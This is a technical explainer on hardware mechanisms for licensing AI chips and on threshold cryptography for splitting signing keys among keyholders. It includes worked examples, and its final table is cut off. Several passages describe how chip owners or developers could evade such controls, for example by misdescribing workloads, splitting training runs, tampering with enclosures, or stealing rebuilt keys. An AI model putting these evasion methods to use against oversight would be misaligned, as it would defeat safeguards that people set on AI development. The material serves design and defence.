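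An interlock can also enforce a license that limits the size of a training run, which a security block can't do by counting the uses of its own switch. Each interlock keeps a list of every chip whose work has fed into its data, with the FLOP each has performed, and sends the list along with any data it passes on. The receiving interlock merges that list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With separate entries for each chip, A records the correct total of 3,000, whereas adding B's total to its own would count A's 2,000 twice and give 5,000. For a million chips the list takes about 30 MB.

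### The enclosure

An owner with physical access to the guarantee processor could rewire the chip to bypass it, so both go inside a secure enclosure, which could hold a single chip or a whole rack. Sensors detect a break-in, for instance by measuring the electrical resistance of a conducting mesh in the walls, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. After an alarm, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims about its work.

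A license rule needs a stronger response to tampering than visible signs of damage, because an owner could otherwise open the enclosure, disconnect the guarantee processor and keep computing until an inspector arrived. Petrie and Aarne would have the device permanently disable the chip by releasing a surge from charged capacitors, closing antifuses throughout the chip, or igniting nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy circuits. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The keyholders could then stop a chip by withholding licenses, but could not order its destruction.

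Heat makes the enclosure difficult to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air or liquid has to carry that heat out through walls meant to keep tools from getting in. Enclosing a whole tray or rack is simpler, but parts fail, and a technician who opens the enclosure to replace one is hard to tell from an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips and never opening the enclosure.

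### One hardened point or many small ones

Security blocks depend on little outside their own circuits. They have no firmware to replace and, in the main version, no secret to steal. However, the factory must have built every block as designed, and outsiders could check this only by cutting up and imaging a sample of chips. A guarantee processor also depends on correct manufacturing, as well as on its firmware, private key, clock and enclosure. Its advantage is that the keyholders can change what it enforces.

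Ansari compares the physical security of blocks spread across the chip with that of a single guarantee processor. The blocks are exposed, with no single boundary protecting them, but they are redundant. The guarantee processor is easier to shield but is a single point of failure. Ansari favors the enclosed processor for verifying international agreements. For domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, Ansari would start with the performance counters that chips already have.

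An attacker may not need to defeat every block. Petrie writes in one place that they would and in another that defeating a majority would be enough. Chips can also run with some parts switched off. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing units switched on, partly so that it can use chips with defects. If a block controlled only something inside one such unit, the owner could leave that unit off and use the rest. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path data can take, so the number of blocks on each path matters more than the total.

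A flexHEG device could have some redundancy too. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer two agree on. They warn that more processors could give a saboteur more chances to interfere with legitimate work.

Commercial pressure is a reason against building security features into the AI chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tightening such a feature may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip, and favors separate hardware that can specialize in security. That supports putting a guarantee processor on its own card or board, and weakens the case for security blocks, which a chip company has to design in from the start. The two approaches can be combined, though, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra protections for a chip with security blocks.

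### What exists and how long the rest would take

Petrie's paper on security blocks gives estimates and a threat analysis but reports no simulation or test chip. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use from outside and has no interlock. The 2024 memo behind the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both designs as requiring research and development, meaning that neither had a working prototype. There is also no known case of enforcement by simpler means. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma wrote in November 2026 that there was no widely documented case in which a major chipmaker had publicly acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

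Many of the parts are available. The guarantee processor could start from an open-source security processor such as OpenTitan. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap estimates 2 to 10 person-years of work for an enclosure that only reveals tampering, and 12 to 44 for the processor. Software that can recognize what a workload is doing would take at least another 28 person-years, but a plain license check doesn't need it.

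Getting the result into most of the world's AI computing would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A program that began in January 2027 would therefore finish 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne assume that the stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, old chips would stay useful for longer.

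Adding flexHEG parts to existing servers, or repurposing their processors through new firmware, might take two to four years if integration proves easy. Even that would have missed Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027. They wanted flexHEGs in place for the data centers that companies plan to build before 2030, because those may house AI development for years afterward.

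## What the keyholders approve: a chip, a workload, a rule or the whole fleet

In the license designs described so far, the keyholders approve one chip, or one security block on it, for a limited time. In other proposals, they sign something different. Ansari groups three proposals as multiparty control of training runs, but the parties approve a training run in only two of them. In the third, a set of governments approves operating licenses for chips. Keyholders could also sign changes to the rules that chips enforce, or a single license that works on every chip in the world.

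The scope of each approval determines whom the keyholders can stop. If they license chips individually, they can shut down one company and leave its rival running. They can't do this if they can only license all chips at once.

### A license for one chip

A device license applies to a single chip because it contains that chip's ID, or a nonce that only that chip generated. If the signers know who owns the chip, they can refuse a particular owner, which makes device licenses useful for export control. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, warns that a government issuing such licenses would gain substantially more power over individual users and could abuse it.

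The same report suggests letting a chip run if any one of several major states has signed its license. The states could then disable an owner's chips only if all of them refused to sign. Another option is region locking, where a chip stops unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorized landmark server. Whoever owns the servers decides where chips can run, but can't single out one chip among those in the same place.

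Accepting any one state's signature undermines another use the report has for device licenses, which is to reassure rivals that nobody can license chips reported as lost. A state could hide a data center by claiming that its chips had been lost, and if one state's signature is enough, it can then license those chips itself. To prevent that, the rule has to require a signature from at least one rival, but the rivals together could then also refuse honest owners.

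### A license for one workload

Under a workload license, the keyholders approve a job, such as running a certain training program on certain data with 20,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues proposed this kind of license, with chips processing a workload only after all parties had signed it. They wanted extra scrutiny for the riskiest uses of finished models as well as for training. To enforce such a license, a chip has to recognize the approved job.

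The standard way to tie a signature to a file is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Petrie and Aarne describe most of the parts needed to bind a license to a job with hashes, though not as a single protocol. It could work as follows.

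1. The developer writes a job description that lists the hashes of the program, the data and the starting model, the number of chips, and the maximum FLOP.
2. The keyholders read the description, and at least m of them sign its hash.
3. The guarantee processor hashes the description it receives and checks the signatures against that hash.
4. As the program, data and model load, the processor hashes each of them and blocks the job if any hash differs from the one in the description.
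5. The processor counts the FLOP and stops the job at the maximum.

The hashes guarantee that the chips load exactly the files in the approved description, but the keyholders may not have understood what those files would do. A program can take instructions from its data, so one that looks harmless may behave differently once it reads a particular file. Petrie and Aarne point out that there are mathematical limits to what analyzing a program in advance can reveal, though they are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads.

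A developer could also misdescribe the work as a whole. In one of Petrie and Aarne's examples, a company claims that 80% of its data center runs finished models and 20% trains new ones, when the entire facility is working on one large training run. In another, it presents the stages of a single run as several unrelated jobs.

One remedy is for the developer to declare a compute graph, a list of the job's mathematical operations and the data that moves between them. If the developer declares the whole graph in advance, the keyholders can sign it. But a mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses the data to pick which part of the network processes each piece of input, so the developer can't list the operations beforehand. Petrie and Aarne's alternative is to declare each operation as it happens. The keyholders would then have to sign limits on the job and rely on the guarantee processor to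 check the declared operations against those limits.

The processor can test whether a declaration is true by redoing a random sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as fast as one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could redo roughly one operation in 192. They estimate that a chip runs about ten kernels (the small programs that make up a GPU's work) per second, or 864,000 a day, of which the processor could redo 4,500. If an operator falsified one kernel in a thousand, the chance of escaping notice for a day would be

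0.999⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

This assumes that the kernels are similar in size, that the operator can't predict which ones the processor will redo, and that the processor reads the chip's real memory rather than a faked copy.

Splitting a large run into small ones requires a different check, because each small run may match its description perfectly. The developer has to bring the half-trained model from one run into the next, and could disguise it as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore hash all incoming data and require either an auditor's confirmation that the data is genuine or proof that the same hash existed some months earlier. Suppose that chips stop every job at 10²⁶ FLOP and that unexplained data must be three months old. A developer who wanted 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give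 30 months.)

Keyholders also can't tell from a license for a small job what the chips did during the rest of the week. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for monitoring large training runs, would have developers prove which runs they carried out, as part of showing that none was forbidden. Keyholders could ask for such a record before each renewal. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest that new licenses could depend on whether auditors have received evidence of how the chips were used. A developer who lied would then keep the current license until it expired but might not receive another.

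At least one keyholder has to read the job description, which may contain trade secrets. Because the signature covers only a hash of the description, one trusted auditor among the keyholders could read the full text, and the others could sign the hash based on the auditor's assessment. Fewer parties would see the secrets, but a 3-of-5 approval would then depend on one party's judgment.

The keyholders could approve the trained model instead of the training job. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe model locking, in which the chips encrypt the model's weights during training and an outside party, or several parties jointly, controls the decryption key. The developer can train and evaluate the model but needs approval to deploy it or pass it on. The keyholders can therefore wait for test results before deciding, whereas a training license requires a decision before anyone knows what the model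 will be able to do. However, the keyholders can't take back a decryption key once they release it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking doesn't prevent misuse inside the company after training.

### A change to the rules

Keyholders who sign a rule update change what every chip that installs it will permit. The rule might be that no chip may contribute to a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP unless the model has passed certain safety tests. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would have this power, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. The keyholders don't need to see individual jobs, so developers don't have to reveal secrets or wait for each job to be approved. A general rule can still target a particular state, though. *International Security Applications* gives the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state.

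Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for checking an update under a k-of-n rule, which is another name for m-of-n. The device stores a list of authorized signers, each with a name and a public key. An update arrives with a list of signatures, each labeled with a signer's name.

1. The device computes the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware, a 256-bit fingerprint, and starts with an empty set of valid signers.
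2. It takes the first signature. If the name on it is not on the authorized list, the device skips it.
3. If the name is already in the set of valid signers, the device skips the signature as a duplicate.
4. Otherwise it checks the signature against the firmware hash, using the public key stored for that name. If the signature passes, it adds the name to the set.
5. Once the set contains k names, the device accepts the update without reading further.
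6. If not, it goes on to the next signature. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

Suppose that k is 3 and that Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Emi are authorized. Six signatures arrive in this order.

| Signature | What the device does | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, genuine | Counts it | 1 |
| Faye, genuine but not on the list | Skips it | 1 |
| Ana, again | Skips it as a duplicate | 1 |
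| Ben, forged | Checks it and finds it invalid | 1 |
| Ben, genuine | Counts it | 2 |
| Carla, genuine | Counts it and accepts the update | 3 |

The device adds a name to the set only after verifying that person's signature. If it added Ben's name before checking, anyone could block his vote by sending a fake signature ahead of the real one.

The duplicate check compares names, not keys. If the authorized list contained the same public key under two names, its holder would count twice. Whoever compiles the list has to make sure every key on it is different.

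Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole firmware might require a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a preset range might need fewer signatures. The device would have to determine the type of change from the update itself, because an attacker could label a complete replacement as a minor adjustment.

Updates can also change the list of signers and the number of signatures required, so under a plain 3-of-5 rule, any three members could sign an update that removes the other two. Requiring more signatures for changes to the list than for other updates protects against this only if no other type of update can change the list. New firmware can contain new code for checking signatures, so a group large enough to replace all the firmware could abolish the stricter rule. The rule would have to be enforced by a part of the device that no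 update can alter, and Petrie and Aarne say that any firm commitment about future updates needs such a part. However, nobody could patch a flaw in that part.

The signers of rule updates can stop chips only if the updates expire. *International Security Applications* describes a basic arrangement in which every approver must sign a change, each update lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and a chip locks down when its update expires. Any approver can block a new rule, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current rules, so one approver's refusal can't shut down the fleet.

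### One license for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), a blog post from that January, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a license for all chips at once. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and would turn to hardware only if convinced that the world needed something stronger. Industrial-scale AI hardware would then contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three out of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation.

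The signatures would not be specific to any device, so one set would keep every device running. Optionally, the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. This would make it hard for the three bodies to stop publishing signatures while secretly giving a license to a favored government.

Buterin wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, giving people time to prepare. A fleet-wide license is useless against smugglers, because a stolen chip runs on the same license as every other chip. But it also prevents the signers from favoring some chip owners over others. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law. Exemptions would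 be harder to make if the hardware treated all devices alike, and inspectors could check the hardware at random.

The same property makes the license blunt. If the three bodies stop signing, a hospital's diagnostic system stops along with a dangerous training run. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any one of them can cause this, either by refusing to sign or because its signing office has broken down. *International Security Applications* suggests a backstop for rule-based agreements that would soften the effect here too. Chips in small enough clusters could always run, as could certain workloads that the authorities had previously approved. Those workloads would in effect have workload licenses that never expire.

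Buterin doesn't want the scheme to cover consumer devices, so the reduction he hopes for depends on how much of the world's computing power is in controlled hardware. If older chips without the trusted component still supplied 30% of it, a refusal to sign would cut the total by 70% at most. He describes the scheme as a stopgap because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

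A fleet-wide license also needs different protection against reuse. A nonce from one chip would tie the license to that chip, so the license has to carry something common to all of them, such as the week number. Having chips accept only licenses numbered higher than the last would not be enough if each license added a week's worth of work to a chip's usage allowance. After two years, about 104 licenses would be public, and a new chip could load them in order and run for two years after the signers had stopped. The chip therefore needs a clock that its owner can't set back, even by cutting the power.

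In return, delivery is simple because chips send no requests and all receive the same small file. An isolated data center could receive it through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for delivering licenses. Buterin thought the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. But a radio station could broadcast a file this small, so the nuisance may not be much of a safeguard.

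### Signing two billion requests a day

The amount of signing depends heavily on what the keyholders approve. Petrie's paper on security blocks assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to

10⁶ × 10³ × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 signatures a second.

| What the keyholders approve | Signatures each signer makes |
|---|---|
| Every block on a million chips, twice a day | about 23,000 a second |
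| Every chip in a fleet of a million, once a week | about 1.7 a second |
| A workload | one per job |
| A rule update that lasts three months | one every three months |
| The whole fleet, once a week | one a week |

Computers can sign 23,000 times a second, but signing that often keeps a private key in constant use on a machine connected to the licensing system. A keyholder that signs once a week could keep its key disconnected the rest of the time.

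A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a single signature cover many requests. Suppose four blocks send requests A, B, C and D. The keyholders' computer hashes each request. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, giving AB, and does the same with C and D, giving CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which is the only value the keyholders sign.

The block that sent request B then receives the signed root, the hash of A, and CD. It hashes its own request, combines that hash with the hash of A to get AB, then combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root and the signature is valid, the keyholders approved request B. If an owner inserted a request that the keyholders had left out, the result would not match the signed root.

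With four requests, each block needs two extra hashes, and every doubling of the number of requests adds one more. For two billion requests the number is

log₂(2 × 10⁹) ≈ 30.9, or 31 hashes.

At 32 bytes each, the hashes come to about 1 kB per block. In practice the keyholders would sign at least two trees a day, because each block makes two requests. A tree of one billion requests needs 30 hashes for each request. Each chip could be sent much less data than 1,000 separate sets of hashes. If its blocks are side by side in the tree, the chip can compute the lowest ten levels from its own nonces. In a tree of two billion requests, it would then need only the other 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and the signatures from outside.

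The tree moves some of the work to the chip. Every block needs a circuit that computes hashes, and Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors per block doesn't list one. Chips also have to wait for the next tree. If the keyholders signed one every hour, a cluster restarting after a power failure could be idle for up to an hour, plus the time it takes to deliver the licenses.

A hash tree reduces the signing to a few signatures a day, but each license still covers a single device rather than the whole fleet. The keyholders still choose which requests go into the tree and can leave out any owner they want to cut off. They can't tell from the root alone which requests it covers, so if one party built the tree and the others signed the root without checking, that party could add requests nobody else had approved. To prevent this, each keyholder would have to check the list of requests and rebuild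 the tree before signing, which takes about four billion hash computations for two billion requests.

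## Splitting one key among several holders

A chip can enforce an m-of-n rule while storing only one public key if the keyholders divide the matching private key among themselves. They must split it so that any m of them can recover the key, while fewer than m learn nothing about it. This technique, called secret sharing, dates from 1979.

Cutting the key into pieces would be insecure. If five keyholders each held a fifth of a 256-bit key, four of them together would be missing only about 51 bits, which a large computer could find by trying roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Physical locks can enforce an m-of-n rule but require too many locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists whose cabinet should open only when six or more are present. The solution requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. A 3-of-5 rule would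 require ten locks, one to keep out each pair of keyholders, and each person would carry six keys.

### Hiding a number in a curve

Shamir used polynomials to split a secret. Two points fix a straight line, but a line through only one known point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. Three points fix a parabola, and in general m points fix a polynomial of degree m − 1. A dealer chooses a random polynomial of that degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each keyholder one other point on it.

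Suppose the secret is 7 and the rule is 3-of-5. The dealer needs a polynomial of degree 2 and picks two random numbers for it, 3 and 5:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17.

| Keyholder (x) | 7 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 147 | 11 |

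To recover the secret, three keyholders multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results. The weight for keyholder i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two participants j. For keyholders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, which gives

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 10 = 7.

Keyholders 3, 4 and 5 have weights 10, −15 and 6, and get 100 − 210 + 66 = −44. Adding 17 three times also gives 7. Some groups have fractional weights, but these also become whole numbers modulo 17. Dividing by 3, for example, is the same as multiplying by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1.

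A thief who steals the first two shares knows that f(1) = 15 and f(2) = 16. With the same weights, the secret is 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 plus the third share, so the third share must be the secret plus 3. Each possible secret fits exactly one value of the third share and one polynomial.

| If the secret were | The polynomial would be | And the third share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 5x + 10x² | 3 |
| 1 | 1 + 12x + 2x² | 4 |
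| 7 | 7 + 3x + 5x² | 10 |
| 16 | 16 + 15x + x² | 2 |

The dealer drew both random numbers uniformly from 0 to 16, so the 17 polynomials are equally likely and the thief knows no more about the secret than before the theft. The dealer must be able to draw 0 because the polynomial 14 + x passes through both stolen points. If the dealer never used 0 as the coefficient of x², the thief could rule out 14 as the secret.

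The remainders also help hide the secret. Without them, the first two shares would be 15 and 33, and a thief who held both and knew that the dealer used only non-negative whole numbers could narrow the secret to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.

Real keys use a prime of about 256 bits in place of the number 17, and each share is about as long as the key itself. A thief with fewer than m shares learns nothing about the key from them, however much computing power the thief has. The public key does determine the private key, but computing the private key from it is infeasible with today's computers, even with those shares.

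Shamir also described giving some people more than one share. In his example, a company's president holds three shares, vice-presidents two and other executives one, so that under a 3-of-n rule the president can act alone. A chip scheme could likewise give one regulator two shares, although that regulator would then need only one partner.

### What the dealer could do wrong

The dealer knows the whole key before anyone else has a share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a threshold signature protocol published by the RFC Editor, lists what participants must trust a dealer to do: generate good random numbers, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares. If a chip maker dealt the shares and kept a copy of the key, it could license chips without asking any of the keyholders, who could not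 detect this from their shares.

A dealer could also hand out bad shares, by mistake or to sabotage the scheme. Suppose keyholder 3 receives 11 instead of 10. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 would then recover 8, and keyholders 3, 4 and 5 would recover 0. Six of the ten possible groups include keyholder 3 and would get a wrong key, while the other four would get the correct key, 7. The error might go unnoticed until a chip rejected a license.

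Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, gave keyholders a way to check their own shares. The dealer publishes disguised versions of the polynomial's coefficients. A common disguise is to raise a fixed number to the power of the coefficient and keep the remainder modulo a prime, because with large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to reverse this. For the toy example, the fixed number can be 8 and the prime 103, since the powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat after exactly 17 steps. The dealer publishes

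8⁷ = 72, 8³ = 100 and 8⁵ = 14 (all modulo 103).

Keyholder 3 combines these in the same way that the polynomial combines the coefficients, using 3 and 3² = 9 as exponents:

72 × 100³ × 14⁹ = 93 (modulo 103).

The correct share passes, because 8¹⁰ is also 93. The bad share gives 8¹¹ = 23, so keyholder 3 knows something is wrong without seeing anyone else's share. The first published number, 72, is also the public key the chips would store, so the keyholders can confirm that their shares belong to that key.

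The check works only if everyone sees the same published numbers. The RFC Editor's protocol requires participants to stop if their copies differ or if a share fails the check. The group can also use the numbers to detect a keyholder who contributes a false share later, when the group recovers the key. The checks cannot detect a dealer who hands out valid shares but keeps a copy of the key.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

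In *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, Pedersen (1991) removed the dealer by having every member of the group deal a secret of its own. This is called distributed key generation, and for five keyholders it works as follows.

1. Each keyholder picks a random secret and computes its public value, which in the toy example is 8 raised to that secret. It publishes a sealed commitment to the value.
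2. When all five commitments are in, the keyholders open them. The sealing prevents the last keyholder from choosing a value in response to the others.
3. They multiply the five public values together to get the group's public key.
4. Each keyholder splits its own secret with its own polynomial, publishes the numbers for Feldman's check, and privately sends one signed share to each of the others.
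5. Each keyholder checks the shares it receives. If one fails, it publishes that share and the sender's signature as evidence, and stops.
6. Otherwise, each keyholder adds up the five shares it now has, including the one from its own polynomial. The total is its share of the group's private key.

Suppose the five secrets are 4, 11, 2, 15 and 9. They add up to 41, which is 7 modulo 17. Their public values are 79, 23, 64, 66 and 76, and the product of these values is 72 modulo 103. The group now has the same pair of keys as in the dealer's example, but no one has computed the private key, 7. Adding five polynomials of degree 2 gives another polynomial of degree 2, so any three keyholders can still recover the key from their totals.

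Pedersen assumed an honest majority, specifically that n is at least 2m − 1. A 3-of-5 rule just meets this condition, but a 4-of-5 rule does not, because a threshold of four requires at least seven keyholders. If three of the five cheated, they could not sign by themselves, but the two honest ones would be too few to continue without them. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* offers a variant of the share check for such cases, with a formal proof of security. It explains that most research assumes an honest majority mainly because a corrupt participant then can't stop the honest ones from finishing.

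*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that even a few cheaters can influence which key Pedersen's protocol produces. If the group drops members whose shares fail and continues with the rest, a cheater who has seen the public values can compute the key with and without its own contribution, then decide whether to get itself dropped. Choosing between two random keys raises the chance of getting one with a particular property, such as an even last digit, from 1/2 to 3/4. The cheater still doesn't learn the private key. The paper also presents a protocol without this bias, which requires more communication, and proves that Pedersen's version is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures.

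For chip licensing, getting everyone to take part may be the harder problem. *Federated Distributed Key Generation* (2025) points out that the usual protocols need full and timely participation, and otherwise abort or restart. Petrie's security blocks have the public key built into their wiring, so a keyholder who kept missing the session could delay production of the chip. But five institutions that know each other can schedule a session in advance, and would have to repeat it only for each new key.

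Distributed key generation is already in use outside AI. *Treasure Hunting Together* (drand, 2023) describes how drand, a network whose members jointly produce public random numbers, uses Pedersen's protocol with Feldman's checks. Official guidance is less advanced. NIST, the US standards institute, is still collecting reference material, and in January 2026 it asked for public submissions of threshold schemes, including schemes for key generation (NIST, 2026).

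### What happens when the key comes back together

*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2018) explains that secret sharing protects a key in storage but doesn't solve the problem of using it. Ordinary signing software takes the whole private key as input. If three keyholders even once load their shares into a computer that rebuilds the key and signs a license, that computer holds everything needed to issue licenses alone.

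Shamir proposed such a machine for a company that signs its checks digitally. Three executives insert magnetic cards holding their shares, and the machine rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys its copy. He noted that the machine stores no secrets and so needs no protection against inspection. It does need protection against alteration. If someone changed it to keep the key, it would still sign the check as usual, and the executives would have no reason to suspect anything. Whoever controlled the machine could then sign alone, despite the 3-of-5 rule.

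A company that discovered the theft could tell its bank to stop accepting the old key, but chips may not allow this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes storing the license provider's public key in unmodifiable memory. A chip built that way would accept licenses signed with the stolen private key for as long as it worked.

A key can leak even if the operator is honest. Brandão and colleagues list software flaws such as Heartbleed and Spectre, which let attackers read private memory, and a cold-boot attack that recovers keys from memory chips seconds to minutes after the chips are removed from a computer. Other attackers induce an error during signing and recover the key from the faulty result.

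### One rebuild in a hardware security module

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that signs with the keys it holds and is designed not to release them. It is probably the best place to rebuild a key. Suppose three keyholders rebuild a key there only once, to sign a single license. Each encrypts its share so that only the module can read it, and the module rebuilds the key, signs the license and erases its memory. If everything works as intended, the operator never sees the key and can't issue a second license.

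The operator could still cheat. It could give the keyholders its own computer's encryption key instead of the module's, and then read the three shares they send. To rule this out, the keyholders would have to check a certificate from the module's manufacturer. The operator could also have the module copy the key to a second module before erasing it, since such devices normally support backup.

The simplest attack does not require removing the key from the module. While the module holds the complete key, the operator could follow the approved license with another, for 10,000 chips, that the keyholders know nothing about. To prevent this, each keyholder could send the hash of the license it approves along with its share, and the module would sign only a license that matched all three hashes. The module's firmware would have to enforce this rule, and the keyholders would have to verify that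 the module was running that firmware.

Even this single rebuild makes the security of an arrangement meant to require three independent institutions depend on one module, its manufacturer and its firmware. This is still safer than keeping the key in one office, because a thief has to find three shares or break into the module during the rebuild, but a dishonest operator who controls the firmware needs only the module to get the key.

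Expiring licenses make repeated rebuilds likely. If each rebuild had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the key, independently of the others, weekly signing for five years would leak it with a probability of

1 − 0.999²⁶¹ ≈ 23%,

and daily signing would raise this to 84%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but whatever the true chance, it accumulates. Leaving the key in the module between signings would avoid the repeated assembly, but it would also keep the complete key permanently in one place. Threshold signatures avoid the dilemma because the holders compute a signature from their shares without ever assembling the key.

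### Where rebuilding is reasonable

Rebuilding a key from its shares does little harm when whoever rebuilds it was already entitled to the whole key. Suppose a license needs signatures from three of five keyholders in a multisignature scheme, and one of them, a regulator, keeps its own complete key in a security module. The regulator splits a backup into three shares, any two of which recover the key, and stores them in vaults in three cities. If a fire destroys the module, officials bring two shares together and load the recovered key into a replacement. No other institution gains any power, and if the key leaked during the recovery, the thief could produce only one of the three required signatures.

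Shamir also gave backup as one of the scheme's main uses. Keeping several full copies of a key protects against loss but gives thieves more places to steal it from. With 3-of-5 sharing, fires could destroy two shares and thieves could secretly copy two of the remaining three, and the owner could still recover the key. The thieves could not, because they would have only two shares.

Rebuilding also suits a secret that the keyholders intend to release. Under the model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, for example, the keyholders could hold shares of a model's decryption key and hand them over when they approve the model's deployment. The developer would then have the complete key, as intended. Each model would need its own key, because otherwise approving the first one would unlock all the rest.

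## Multisignatures and threshold signatures: approving without a complete key

Keyholders can approve a license in two ways without rebuilding a shared key. They can each sign with their own complete key, as in a multisignature, or use their shares of one key to compute a threshold signature together.

### A list of separate signatures

A list of separate signatures needs no new cryptography, and the keyholders don't have to talk to each other or be online at the same time. One can sign on Monday, on a computer that has never been connected to a network, and another on Thursday. If a third doesn't reply, the chip's owner can ask a fourth. The finished license also shows which keyholders approved it.

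With multisignatures, the chip has to store every keyholder's public key and check m signatures instead of one. The keys and signatures are small with today's algorithms. A compressed ECDSA public key takes 33 bytes and a signature 64 bytes, so a 3-of-5 rule needs 165 bytes of keys on the chip and 192 bytes of signatures with each license.

### Signatures that add up

The signatures in a list can sometimes be merged into one. Schnorr signatures allow this because they use only addition and multiplication by a public number. With the toy numbers used earlier for splitting a key, the private key s is 7 and the public key is 8⁷ = 72, where powers of 8 are taken modulo 103 and exponents modulo 17.

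1. The signer picks a secret random number r and computes R = 8ʳ.
2. It hashes R, the public key and the license together to get a number c, the challenge.
3. It computes z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair R and z.

Anyone can check that 8ᶻ = R × 72ᶜ, which holds because z = r + cs and so 8ᶻ = 8ʳ × (8ˢ)ᶜ. The random r hides the private key, since z alone is equally consistent with every possible s. Cryptographers call r a nonce, but "signing nonce" is clearer because a license request also has a nonce, which is sent in the open, while r must stay secret.

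Suppose three keyholders each have a complete private key (4, 11 and 9), with public keys 79, 23 and 76. To make an aggregated multisignature, they multiply their R values together and use the result to compute one challenge, c. Each keyholder then returns rᵢ + c × sᵢ, and the sum passes the usual check against the product of the three public keys, 72. The chip checks one signature, but the keyholders now have to exchange their R values before they can sign.

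Aggregation by itself requires every key holder to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chip still stores all five public keys, and the license also has to state which three holders signed so that the chip can multiply the right keys together.

It also allows an attack that a plain list does not. A dishonest third keyholder could wait until the others had published 79 and 23, then publish 72 as its own public key. The product of the three is 14, which is 8⁵, so this keyholder could sign for the whole group with the private key 5. The usual remedy is to require each keyholder to prove that it knows the private key behind its public key. With large numbers, a cheater who had calculated its public key from the desired product would not know the matching private key.

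### Signing with shares

In a threshold Schnorr signature, the keyholders hold shares of one private key. Signer i returns

zᵢ = rᵢ + c × wᵢ × sᵢ,

where sᵢ is its share and wᵢ is the weight that secret sharing assigns to it in this group of signers. Adding up the parts gives

z = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) + c × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) = r + c × s,

because the weighted shares add up to the private key. Here keyholders 1, 2 and 3 sign with the shares of the key 7 from before, and the challenge happens to be 4.

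| Keyholder | Share | Weight | Signing nonce | R value | Part of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
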